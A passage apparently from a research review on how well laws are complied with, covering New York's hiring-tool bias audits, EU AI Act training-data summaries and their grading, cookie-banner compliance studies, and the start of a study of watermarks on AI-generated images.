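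**Missing data.** Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group could have had. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *k*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then

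k / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced and the impact ratio was exactly 0.8. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 (0.27) to 90/150 (0.60). With the men's rate held at 0.5, the impact ratio would lie between 0.53 and 1.2. A result that just meets the four-fifths rule is therefore consistent with either a serious disadvantage for women or an advantage.

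Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that its assumption is deliberately extreme, since the people who skip a question about race are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could often narrow the limits by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the law does not require this.

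Some vendors and auditors nevertheless made broad claims about the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where most applicants had no recorded race or sex. The team found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

### Why the published audits are a self-selected sample

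Wright and colleagues read 386 impact ratios in the published reports, and nine were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But when Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024, auditors among them said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These are recollections from a small group, and some auditors refused to be interviewed, but the auditors who took part know about unpublished audits that a search of company websites would miss.

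Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken its report down before their study began. A copy saved by other researchers showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked about the report, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

Employers have good reason to be selective. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, although the law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to the EEOC and to rejected applicants who sue. Its lawyers may well advise it to keep the audit private and risk the fine.

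Selective publication can greatly inflate the share of tools that appear to meet the four-fifths rule. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited, and half of the tools fail the rule because their ratio is below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only 5 of the 50 with bad results do, then 40 of the 45 published audits, or 89%, will show a tool that meets the rule, when the true figure for all 100 tools is 50%.

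The selection is incomplete, since 53% of the audits in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it appears to with the nine ratios out of 386, because a single audit reports many ratios and small groups can easily produce an extreme one by chance. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

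Selective publication does the most damage to measurements of change. If employers with poor results stop publishing, the average published ratio will rise even though no tool has improved. Gerchick and colleagues compared the 2023 and 2024 reports for the same tools and found that some of the newer reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. The reports also gave no version number or other sign of whether the vendor had changed the tool in between.

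### How the city has enforced the law

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could find out much more than researchers can, because it can ask employers how they use a tool. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods used, and where the results were posted. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these audits.

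The 17 violations are potential ones, and one company may account for several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. The companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The review therefore shows how carefully the department read those employers' documents, but not how many other employers should have published audits.

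The department relied mostly on complaints to find those, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even if every call had gone through, applicants would still have had difficulty complaining, because they rarely know whether a tool scored them, let alone how much weight the score carried.

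The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. But few complaints could reach it, so it would have seen little evidence either way, and any count of complaints would need correcting for those that got lost. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reading of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified, or to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints, which would have done the most to reveal how many covered employers publish nothing. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative,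 but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and seldom used it.

Soon afterwards the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they comply. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in mid-2025. It is still unclear whether the new leadership has penalised anyone under that law, and a tougher stance on subscriptions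 and hidden fees would not by itself change how employers use hiring tools.

### Whether hiring changed

The best direct evidence of changed conduct is one employer's reply to the emails. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether its New York applicants are better off, because the people who now read their applications may be more or less biased than the software, and no law requires an employer to publish an impact ratio for its recruiters.

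Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. That is plausible, but an employer's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and one reply is not enough to tell how common the response was. They also concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues' data do not resolve this, because they cover only the tools that employers and vendors chose to report on. Some of the earliest audits include data on applicants from before the law took effect, but the collection has no figures for employers that published nothing.

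City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. To find out whether Local Law 144 made hiring fairer, the researchers would need employers' selection records from before July 2023, including records from employers that have never published an audit.

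## Grading the documents a law requires: training data under the EU AI Act

New York's bias audits came in so many forms that researchers first had to work out what each one had measured. The EU AI Act avoids this problem for the *training-data summary*, a public summary of the content used to train a model, which Article 53(1)(d) requires from every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Researchers can therefore compare developers' summaries field by field.

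According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. A newspaper, for example, might want to know whether a developer copied its articles. The summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and it should protect the developer's trade secrets.

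The template is six pages long. In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the type and rough size of the training data. The second part covers the sources: public datasets, private datasets, websites the developer crawled, users' data and AI-generated data. In the third part, the developer explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

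### Presence, completeness and usefulness

The simplest grade measures presence, or whether the developer has published the document under a recognisable name where a reader would look for it. A completeness grade measures how many applicable fields the developer has filled in, and a usefulness grade measures whether the intended reader could act on the answers.

OpenAI's early disclosure for GPT-5 shows why graders need to check what a disclosure contains as well as whether it exists. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces the whole passage on training data from the model's system card. In a single sentence, OpenAI lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. A lenient grader might record that OpenAI had disclosed its training data, but a newspaper could learn nothing from it about its own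 articles.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, broke the assessment into 242 checks. Thirty concern the document itself, such as whether readers can find it, and the rest concern the template's fields. Each check belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a *transparency* score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a *usefulness* score. An evaluator gives each check a mark of 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), and each has a weight reflecting its importance. Checks that don't apply drop out. The score is then

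score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

and a letter grade from A+ to F summarises it. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the scores for each section of the template, but their published figures match this single weighted average over all the applicable checks. A heavily weighted field can therefore change the overall grade considerably.

### A worked item: naming the websites crawled

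A developer that uses its own crawler must list the most relevant internet domains it visited. Open Future quotes the rule as the top 10% of domain names by volume of content scraped. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope. The method has four checks for the domain list, each with a weight of 25, while the check for a date of last update has a weight of 1.

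| Check | Quality | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer provides the required list | Completeness | Transparency |
| The list is accurate | Correctness | Transparency |
| Readers can easily get access to it | Accessibility | Usefulness |
| It is in a readable format | Comprehension | Usefulness |

A developer that publishes a full and accurate list as an unsearchable scanned image might earn all 50 points for transparency but only 12.5 of the 50 for usefulness, with half marks for access and none for format. If the developer writes only that it crawls "a wide range of public websites", it earns nothing on any of the four criteria.

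The published scores for Bielik, a Polish open model, show how much the domain list can affect a model's score. In the section on crawled data, Bielik lost exactly 25 points on each of the four qualities in the table, which is consistent with scoring zero on every check for the domain list. Its usefulness score for that section was 53 out of 103 points, or 51%. A complete and readable list would have raised that score to 100% and the model's overall usefulness score from 71% to about 90%.

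Three of the other four models in the first round scored 100% for transparency on crawled data, apparently because their developers reported no crawling of their own and most of the checks therefore did not apply. The developers may have answered honestly. Bria AI, for instance, described training only on licensed data. But a developer can obtain crawled web pages from a public dataset, which is reported in a different part of the template, so a score of 100% here doesn't mean that a model was trained without scraped websites.

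Accuracy is the hardest to check. An outside evaluator can see that a list exists, but usually cannot tell whether it is accurate if the developer keeps its training data secret.

The grades also depend on the researchers' choices. They set the weights themselves and had not yet tested them with copyright holders, developers or regulators. They counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that disclosed more, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a developer broke the law. One researcher scored each document and another verified the result. They recorded no disagreements, but two people scoring separately would have better shown how much the grades depend on the grader.

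### The count over time

By 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began to apply to new models, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five documents. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The fifth, a Microsoft file for its Phi-4 model, followed much of the template but did not claim to be the required summary. They found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

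Their research group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, has continued the search. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the figures for early August, when the Commission had just gained the power to enforce the duty. The early December figures come from the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Share found |
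|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | No estimate | Unknown |
| Early August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share of required summaries that the lab could find stayed near two thirds. As developers kept releasing models, the lab kept finding both new summaries and new cases where one was missing. Reporting only the 80 summaries found would make compliance seem to have improved sharply, while reporting only the 46 missing ones would make it seem to have collapsed.

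The share of summaries found depends on which models need their own, which the researchers judged themselves in what they call a preliminary analysis. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, one document might legally cover both, but OpenAI said in August that it intended to treat such cases as separate models in future. Google publishes single documents for broad families of models, and 14 of the 46 missing summaries are for Google models. Excluding those 14 would raise the share found to 71%.

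Other adjustments would lower the December share. In August the lab did not count models with a 2027 deadline as missing summaries, but the summaries it has found include about a dozen for Microsoft models that have that deadline because they were released before August 2025, some as early as 2023. Without these, the share would be about 60%. The lab's list of models without summaries also includes none from Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi or Huawei, although the lab named all five in August when it complained that Chinese developers published almost no summaries.

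The count also depends on how hard people search. The lab found some summaries only by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the model's documentation. Maynard's separate dataset listed eleven models from seven providers when last updated.

Despite these problems, the rise from five summaries to 39 is too large to be explained by searching alone. Open Future suggested in December 2025 that developers were delaying until enforcement began, and the timing of the rise is consistent with that. The law almost certainly caused these documents to exist, since a company would have no other reason to fill in the Commission's template.

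### The grades, and what developers left out

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December. The table gives the results for some of the best-known developers and, for comparison, three smaller ones.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+ to B | C+ |
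| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades went mainly to small developers that train on open or licensed data. This shows that a developer can fill in the template without a large legal department. It is weaker evidence that the largest companies could do so just as easily, because a developer that has already published its datasets reveals nothing new by listing them.

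The grades vary little within a company. All six of OpenAI's summaries received the same pair of grades, including those for GPT-5.2 and the much newer GPT-6 Astra. Seven of Anthropic's eight summaries also received the same pair of grades as each other, and the eighth did slightly better on transparency. Both companies seem to have chosen a level of detail and kept to it. Anthropic appears to have complied only for its later models, since the six Claude models listed as missing a summary are all older than the ones that have one.

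In August, the lab described several omissions that recurred across developers:

- **Websites.** No developer had named the specific sites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but Anthropic's summary gave no information about which domains it had scraped.
- **Dataset versions.** Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Each version covers a different period, so a reader cannot look up which pages went into the model.
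- **Crawler names.** Some developers, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers. A website's owner needs the name to block a crawler or to recognise its visits.
- **Vague wording.** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain steps to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for the model in question.

A developer almost certainly has the crawler's name and the Common Crawl version on file and could state both in a few words, so the effort involved is unlikely to explain leaving them out.

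Chinese developers made some progress. In August the lab could find only MiniMax's summary, but by December it had also graded documents from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Their grades were no better than those of the large American companies.

### How developers and the Commission have responded

Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not reply. All three had signed the EU's code of practice, which committed them to publishing the summaries.

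Developers' main objection to detailed disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. They consider the choice and mixture of training data important to making one model better than another, and fear that rivals could copy it. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* replied that trade secrets cannot be a blanket excuse. The organisation later argued that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because the large developers all train on roughly the same public material.

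The objection is weaker against this template than it would be against full publication of the data. The AI Office accepts broad ranges for the size of datasets, as Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complained. A list of domains also does not reveal how a developer filtered the pages or how much weight it gave each source. The list would probably help a copyright lawyer more than a rival. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that developers became more secretive partly to avoid liability. But Open Future's claim that the lists would look nearly identical remains untested while the large developers keep theirs private.

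Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that Commission officials had contacted developers that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The officials asked more than 30 companies to explain how they follow copyright rules, in the same week that the AI Office made its first formal information requests.

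According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission does not plan to audit the training content itself, though it can act on complaints and alerts from its scientific panel. A developer therefore faces more risk from leaving a field blank than from filling it in inaccurately, unless somebody outside the Commission notices the error.

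### What silence means on Hugging Face

Researchers can also search many documents for mentions of a law. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected about 4.2 million repository cards from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications. They searched these cards, where people describe what they have uploaded, for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA".

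Two people then separately classified each match and agreed on 95% of the cards. Many matches were false, partly because "aia" is also the international code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. Removing these left 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, or 0.033% of the total.

Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners said their model complied, and others said its users were responsible for complying. Few explained how they had complied. Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner relied on a computing threshold that appears in the Commission's non-binding guidelines but not in the Act.

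The 99.967% figure is not a rate of non-compliance. Most uploads are not general-purpose models, and many of those that are have until August 2027 to comply. Developers may also comply without mentioning the Act on the card. The Swiss AI Initiative's highly graded summary is a separate PDF file, and SpeakLeash published its own on its website. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 is also a separate file, and in January it contained nothing to connect it with Article 53(1)(d). The search also excluded non-English cards.

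This is null compliance on a much larger scale than in New York, because nobody knows how many of the 4.2 million uploads the law covers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that a mention of the Act doesn't prove compliance either. A smaller study would reveal more about compliance than a search of every card if it identified the general-purpose models released since August 2025 and looked for each one's summary and copyright policy.

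### The Foundation Model Transparency Index and California's AB 2013

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, grades companies instead of individual documents. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

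The averages for the two years are not comparable, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The EU's duties began to apply in the year of the fall, but the Commission could not enforce them until eight months after the edition appeared. The fall therefore does not show that the law failed or made companies more secretive. To measure change, a researcher would have to score the same companies in both years on the indicators that stayed the same.

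California's AB 2013 is a closer match for the EU duty. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering the sources, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and how they cleaned it. The trade publication PYMNTS noted that the statute does not define how much detail is enough or explain how developers should protect trade secrets. xAI sued California at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

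California's law has no standard form, so graders have to decide what counts as a complete answer. Because several developers have to publish under both laws, researchers could grade both documents a company wrote about the same model. If the European documents consistently contained more facts, this would be some evidence that the template led developers to disclose more, though the larger European fines could have the same effect.

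### From a grade to conduct

A grade measures how well a developer describes its training data, not how it obtained the data. Suppose one developer trains on pirated books and names every collection it used, while another licenses all its data but writes only that the material came from "selected partners". The first could get an A and the second a D, although the second treated authors better.

Even so, grading a training-data summary comes closer to measuring the conduct the law is meant to change than grading a safety framework would, because a main purpose of Article 53(1)(d) is to inform copyright holders and others. A developer whose summary rises from a D to an A on usefulness has made a change that matters to those readers. To find out whether better summaries also improve outcomes, researchers would need to ask publishers and authors whether they had used one to opt out, negotiate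 a licence or bring a claim.

The grades don't show whether developers now collect data differently. The most useful facts for finding that out are ones outsiders can check against their own records. For example, if a developer names its crawler, the owner of a news site can search the site's server logs for the crawler's visits and see whether it stayed away from pages the site had closed to it.

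## Testing the product: cookie banners and labels on AI content

A site owner can search the server logs to see what a developer's crawler did, regardless of what the developer wrote about it. The same approach works for many products. A researcher uses the product as a customer would, records how it behaves, and compares that with the company's statements and the law. This is the strongest test available to outsiders, because a company can't pass it by improving its documents. It has to change the product or, as Volkswagen did, build one that detects when it is being tested.

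Cookie banners suit this method well because a researcher can see in one visit whether a website stores advertising cookies, which require consent, and whether it asked for that consent. This largely avoids the coverage problem that made compliance so hard to count in New York.

### A cookie audit, step by step

For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues built a crawler that audits websites automatically and ran it on a list of 97,090 sites popular in the EU and the UK. The steps below mostly follow theirs but also include recording network requests, as other teams do.

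1. **Load the page** in a clean browser, from an internet address inside the EU. Record every cookie the site stores and every request the browser sends to other companies' servers. Don't click on anything yet, because tracking should wait for consent.
2. **Find the banner.** The crawler checks a list that ad blockers use to hide banners, and also looks for anything that sits on top of the rest of the page. It keeps the candidates that contain the word "cookie" in a sentence with a verb, which rules out a bare "cookie policy" link.
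3. **Click "reject".** If the first page of the banner has no such button, open the settings and look there. The crawler counts a click as a refusal only if the banner then disappears.
4. **Browse and record again.** Visit several more pages of the site and scroll to the bottom of each. Bouhoula and colleagues cite an earlier finding that browsing like this raises the number of cookies detected by 36%.
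5. **Repeat with other answers.** Clear the browser and start again, this time accepting, closing the banner, saving its default settings or leaving it alone.
6. **Classify each cookie by purpose.** A cookie that remembers a shopping basket needs no consent, but one used for analytics or advertising does. Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection*, trained software to predict the purpose from the information in the cookie itself, and Bouhoula and colleagues extended it.
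7. **Check a sample by hand.** People visit some of the same sites, and the researchers compare their findings with the software's.

This takes little computing power. Bouhoula and colleagues ran their crawler on one desktop computer at about 300 sites an hour, so the whole list would take about two weeks.

### Estimating the classifier's error

The check by hand produces two figures. *Precision* is the share of the software's alarms that are real, and *recall* is the share of real cases that set off an alarm. Together they allow a correction:

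real cases = alarms × precision / recall

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used an extended version of the same crawler in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. They report 91.5% precision and 65.2% recall for detecting banners with no "reject" button. If the crawler flags 100 banners, about 92 lack the button, but the corrected total is 91.5 / 0.652, or about 140, so the raw count is well short of the true one. This correction holds only if the sites used to measure precision and recall resemble the rest, which is doubtful when researchers apply figures from recent English banners to, say, Latvian ones from 2018.

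A low error rate per cookie can also produce a high error rate per website. Suppose the software misclassifies 1% of harmless cookies as advertising cookies, and a site stores 20 harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. A researcher who wants to report the share of *sites* that break the rules therefore has to check whole sites. Bouhoula and colleagues did this for 500 sites and also measured their cookie classifier's precision, which was 98.6%.

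Bollinger and colleagues' classifier had an average accuracy of 84.4%, so it was wrong about roughly one cookie in six. In a talk with the same title as their paper, Kubicek reported at least one potential violation on 94.7% of almost 30,000 websites. These included cookies in the wrong category and misleading expiry times. This is good evidence that almost all sites had some fault, but the figure doesn't distinguish a site with a wrong expiry time from one that ignores refusals.

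### Three ways for a banner to fail

A website can track visitors without telling them, show them a notice designed to make them agree, or ask properly for consent and ignore the answer. These failures have to be measured in different ways, and a site that corrects one may still have another.

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, 6,759 sites in all, from January to October 2018. They checked the sites by hand for cookie notices in January and again after the GDPR took effect on 25 May. Counting each site once, the share with a notice rose from 46.1% to 62.1%. The average share across the 28 national lists, where an international site counts once for every list it appears on, rose more, from about 33% to 57%.

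Degeling and colleagues found that the sites used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services in January, with no significant change by June. Only 37 sites had begun to wait for explicit consent before tracking, while about 150 had dropped their trackers. This is close to a direct measurement of paper compliance, because the same researchers recorded both the notices and the trackers on the same sites. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show what the sites would have done without the GDPR.

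The 38% of sites without a notice in May were not all breaking the law, since a site that stores no tracking cookies doesn't need one. To count violations, researchers have to find sites that track users but show no notice, and confirm that the notice is really missing. When Dimova and colleagues replayed archived web pages, their software found only 53.2% of the banners that people found by hand, and it couldn't distinguish a banner it had missed from one that was never there.

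Cookie banners can manipulate users by making it harder to refuse than to accept, and nearly all the large studies find this. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 of the 10,000 most popular British websites, all of which used banners from one of five vendors. It set three minimum conditions: consent had to be an explicit act, such as clicking a button; rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything; and optional boxes could not be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent.

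Nouwens and colleagues then tested how the design of a banner affects consent. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into their ordinary browsing, and each person saw every design several times. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page made no difference. Most of the participants were students, and Europeans who see these banners every day may react differently, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The experiment still shows that a manipulative banner can lead to more tracking even when the software correctly applies every choice users make.

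Cookie banners have become more likely to offer a "reject" option. Dimova and colleagues used archived pages to follow 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout September 2018 to September 2024. The share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. But in Bouhoula and colleagues' crawl, which used a list of sites from March 2023, 56.7% of notices still gave no way to refuse.

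A site can show a cookie banner while its software ignores the visitor's answer, and a screenshot cannot reveal this. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) introduced a way to detect it without classifying any cookies. Many banners follow an advertising industry standard under which the banner stores the visitor's answer as a short code, the *consent string*, that advertisers read before they track anyone. The researchers intercepted this code and compared it with what they had clicked.

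The researchers found 1,426 European sites that used the standard. On 141 of them (9.9%), the code recorded consent before the visitor had done anything. They then tested 560 sites by hand, and 38 offered no way to refuse. Refusal was possible on 508, and 27 of those (5.3%) recorded consent to all five of the standard's purposes after the tester had refused. Counting sites with pre-ticked boxes, 304 of the 560 (54%) had at least one suspected violation. To catch mistakes, a second and a third tester repeated samples of the work, the second initially without knowing the first tester's results. Where testers disagreed, the team kept the result with fewer violations and retested every site that used the same vendor.

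Bouhoula and colleagues got a far higher figure, finding that 65.4% of sites that offered a way to refuse probably kept collecting data after a refusal. More recently, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) found that 62% of 602 sites sent more requests to trackers after a crawler rejected cookies than before. The three figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

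| Study | What counted as ignoring a refusal | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Matte and colleagues | The banner recorded consent to all five purposes | 5.3% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | The software found analytics or advertising cookies | 65.4% |
| *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* | Tracker requests rose above the level before any click | 62% |

Matte and colleagues chose a strict definition because a site might claim a legal ground other than consent for some purposes. Counting sites that recorded consent to any purpose would raise their figure to 12%. They also could not detect sites that recorded the refusal correctly and then tracked the visitor anyway. Bouhoula and colleagues could detect such sites, but their definition doesn't distinguish a site that leaves one analytics cookie running from a site that ignores the refusal altogether. Both count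 as failures.

The 62% figure needs the most caution because the number of requests often varies from one page load to the next. Even if the "reject" button had no effect on tracking, requests could still rise after a click on nearly half the sites. The averages are more informative. Sites with a notice sent an average of 43.4 tracker requests before any click, 44.5 after a rejection and 218.5 after an acceptance. On these sites, clicking "reject" prevented nearly all of the extra tracking that clicking "accept" set off. In Matte and colleagues' tests in 2019, the averages were 22.5, 28.8 and 39.6, so rejecting produced more than a third of the increase that accepting did. The difference between the two results is large enough to matter, but the crawls used different sites and methods, so it doesn't establish a trend.

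The 43 requests that sites sent before the visitor had chosen anything are the more serious problem in the new figures. Some may not need consent, because the cookie rule applies only to storing or reading information on the visitor's device. Still, the pattern is old. *Uncovering the Flop of the EU Cookie Law* (2017) found that 65% of European sites let trackers store profiling cookies without prior consent. In Bouhoula and colleagues' crawl, 73.4% of sites probably collected data from visitors who did not interact with the notice.

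Bouhoula and colleagues also found that more popular sites were more likely to have a notice and to include a "reject" button on it, but also more likely to ignore the visitor's choice. A regulator who graded only the banners would rank these sites above smaller ones that track less.

### Objections to the results

Website owners can fairly object that a crawler may misclassify cookies as advertising, but the owners' own labels are no more reliable. Degeling and colleagues found that a large American television network had classed Google's advertising and analytics cookies as necessary, and that an online marketing site had declared all its cookies necessary, which left visitors with nothing to refuse. Researchers can reduce their dependence on either set of labels by looking at how the cookies on a site change with the visitor's choice. If a cookie appears only after a visitor clicks "accept",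 the site's owner evidently treats it as needing consent. If it also appears after "reject", researchers again need the classifier to judge whether it required consent.

Some sites block automated browsers or ask them to solve a puzzle, and a few may show them a different page. Degeling and colleagues ran into such blocks, so they visited all the sites manually. Location also affects results. When Dimova and colleagues visited 500 sites from two addresses, they detected 74% of banners from the European address and 65% from the American one. The choice of software matters as well. *A Large Scale Study of Cookie Banner Interaction Tools* (2023) compared six tools that answer banners on a user's behalf and found that they could change the use of particular types of cookie by up to 640%. Studies that measure change over time should therefore keep the software and the address the same.

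Researchers also disagree about whether to visit sites that use a robots.txt file to turn away automated visitors. Matte and colleagues complied with these files and lost 13% of their sample. Bouhoula and colleagues ignored them, reasoning that the files are meant for search engines. If a study complies, a company can remove itself from the results by adding a line to its robots.txt file.

Many website owners buy a banner from a specialist vendor and may never have checked what it does. Their ignorance doesn't change whether the site complies in substance, because visitors are tracked either way, but it does affect whom a regulator should approach. In Matte and colleagues' manual tests, 37 of 50 sites with a banner from the vendor OneTrust stored consent before the visitor had chosen, compared with 6 of 174 sites that used Quantcast. A gap this wide suggests that the vendors' products or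 instructions played a part.

Dimova and colleagues nevertheless concluded that website owners were responsible for most of the improvements. In 2024, 55% of banners from the vendor Cookiebot had a "reject" option, compared with 13% for a free tool called Cookies Consent and 27% for banners that sites built themselves. No major vendor had moved all its customers to compliant banners, and sites without a vendor improved at about the same time as sites with one. This is reasonable evidence that vendors didn't force the change, but better defaults for new customers may still have helped.

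Degeling and colleagues tested cookie banners directly by installing 28 banner tools on a test website, one at a time, and observing what each did to the cookies. Some tools could only display a notice and could not block cookies. The researchers also found that browsers do not let a website delete another company's cookies, so when a visitor accepts cookies and later changes their mind, the website's owner needs the advertiser's cooperation to remove them.

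### Marks and labels on AI-generated images

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets two duties that outsiders can test in much the same way. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. *Deployers*, the organisations that use such a system, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before these duties applied. They asked each for at least two images, one of "a PhD student" and one a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. When a system refused the second request, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht. They saved the images as an ordinary user would, looked for visible labels, and ran software that searched for three kinds of hidden mark:

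- *metadata*, text stored in the image file alongside the picture;
- an *invisible watermark*, a faint pattern in the picture itself;
- a *digital fingerprint*, a code calculated from the picture that software can match against a database.

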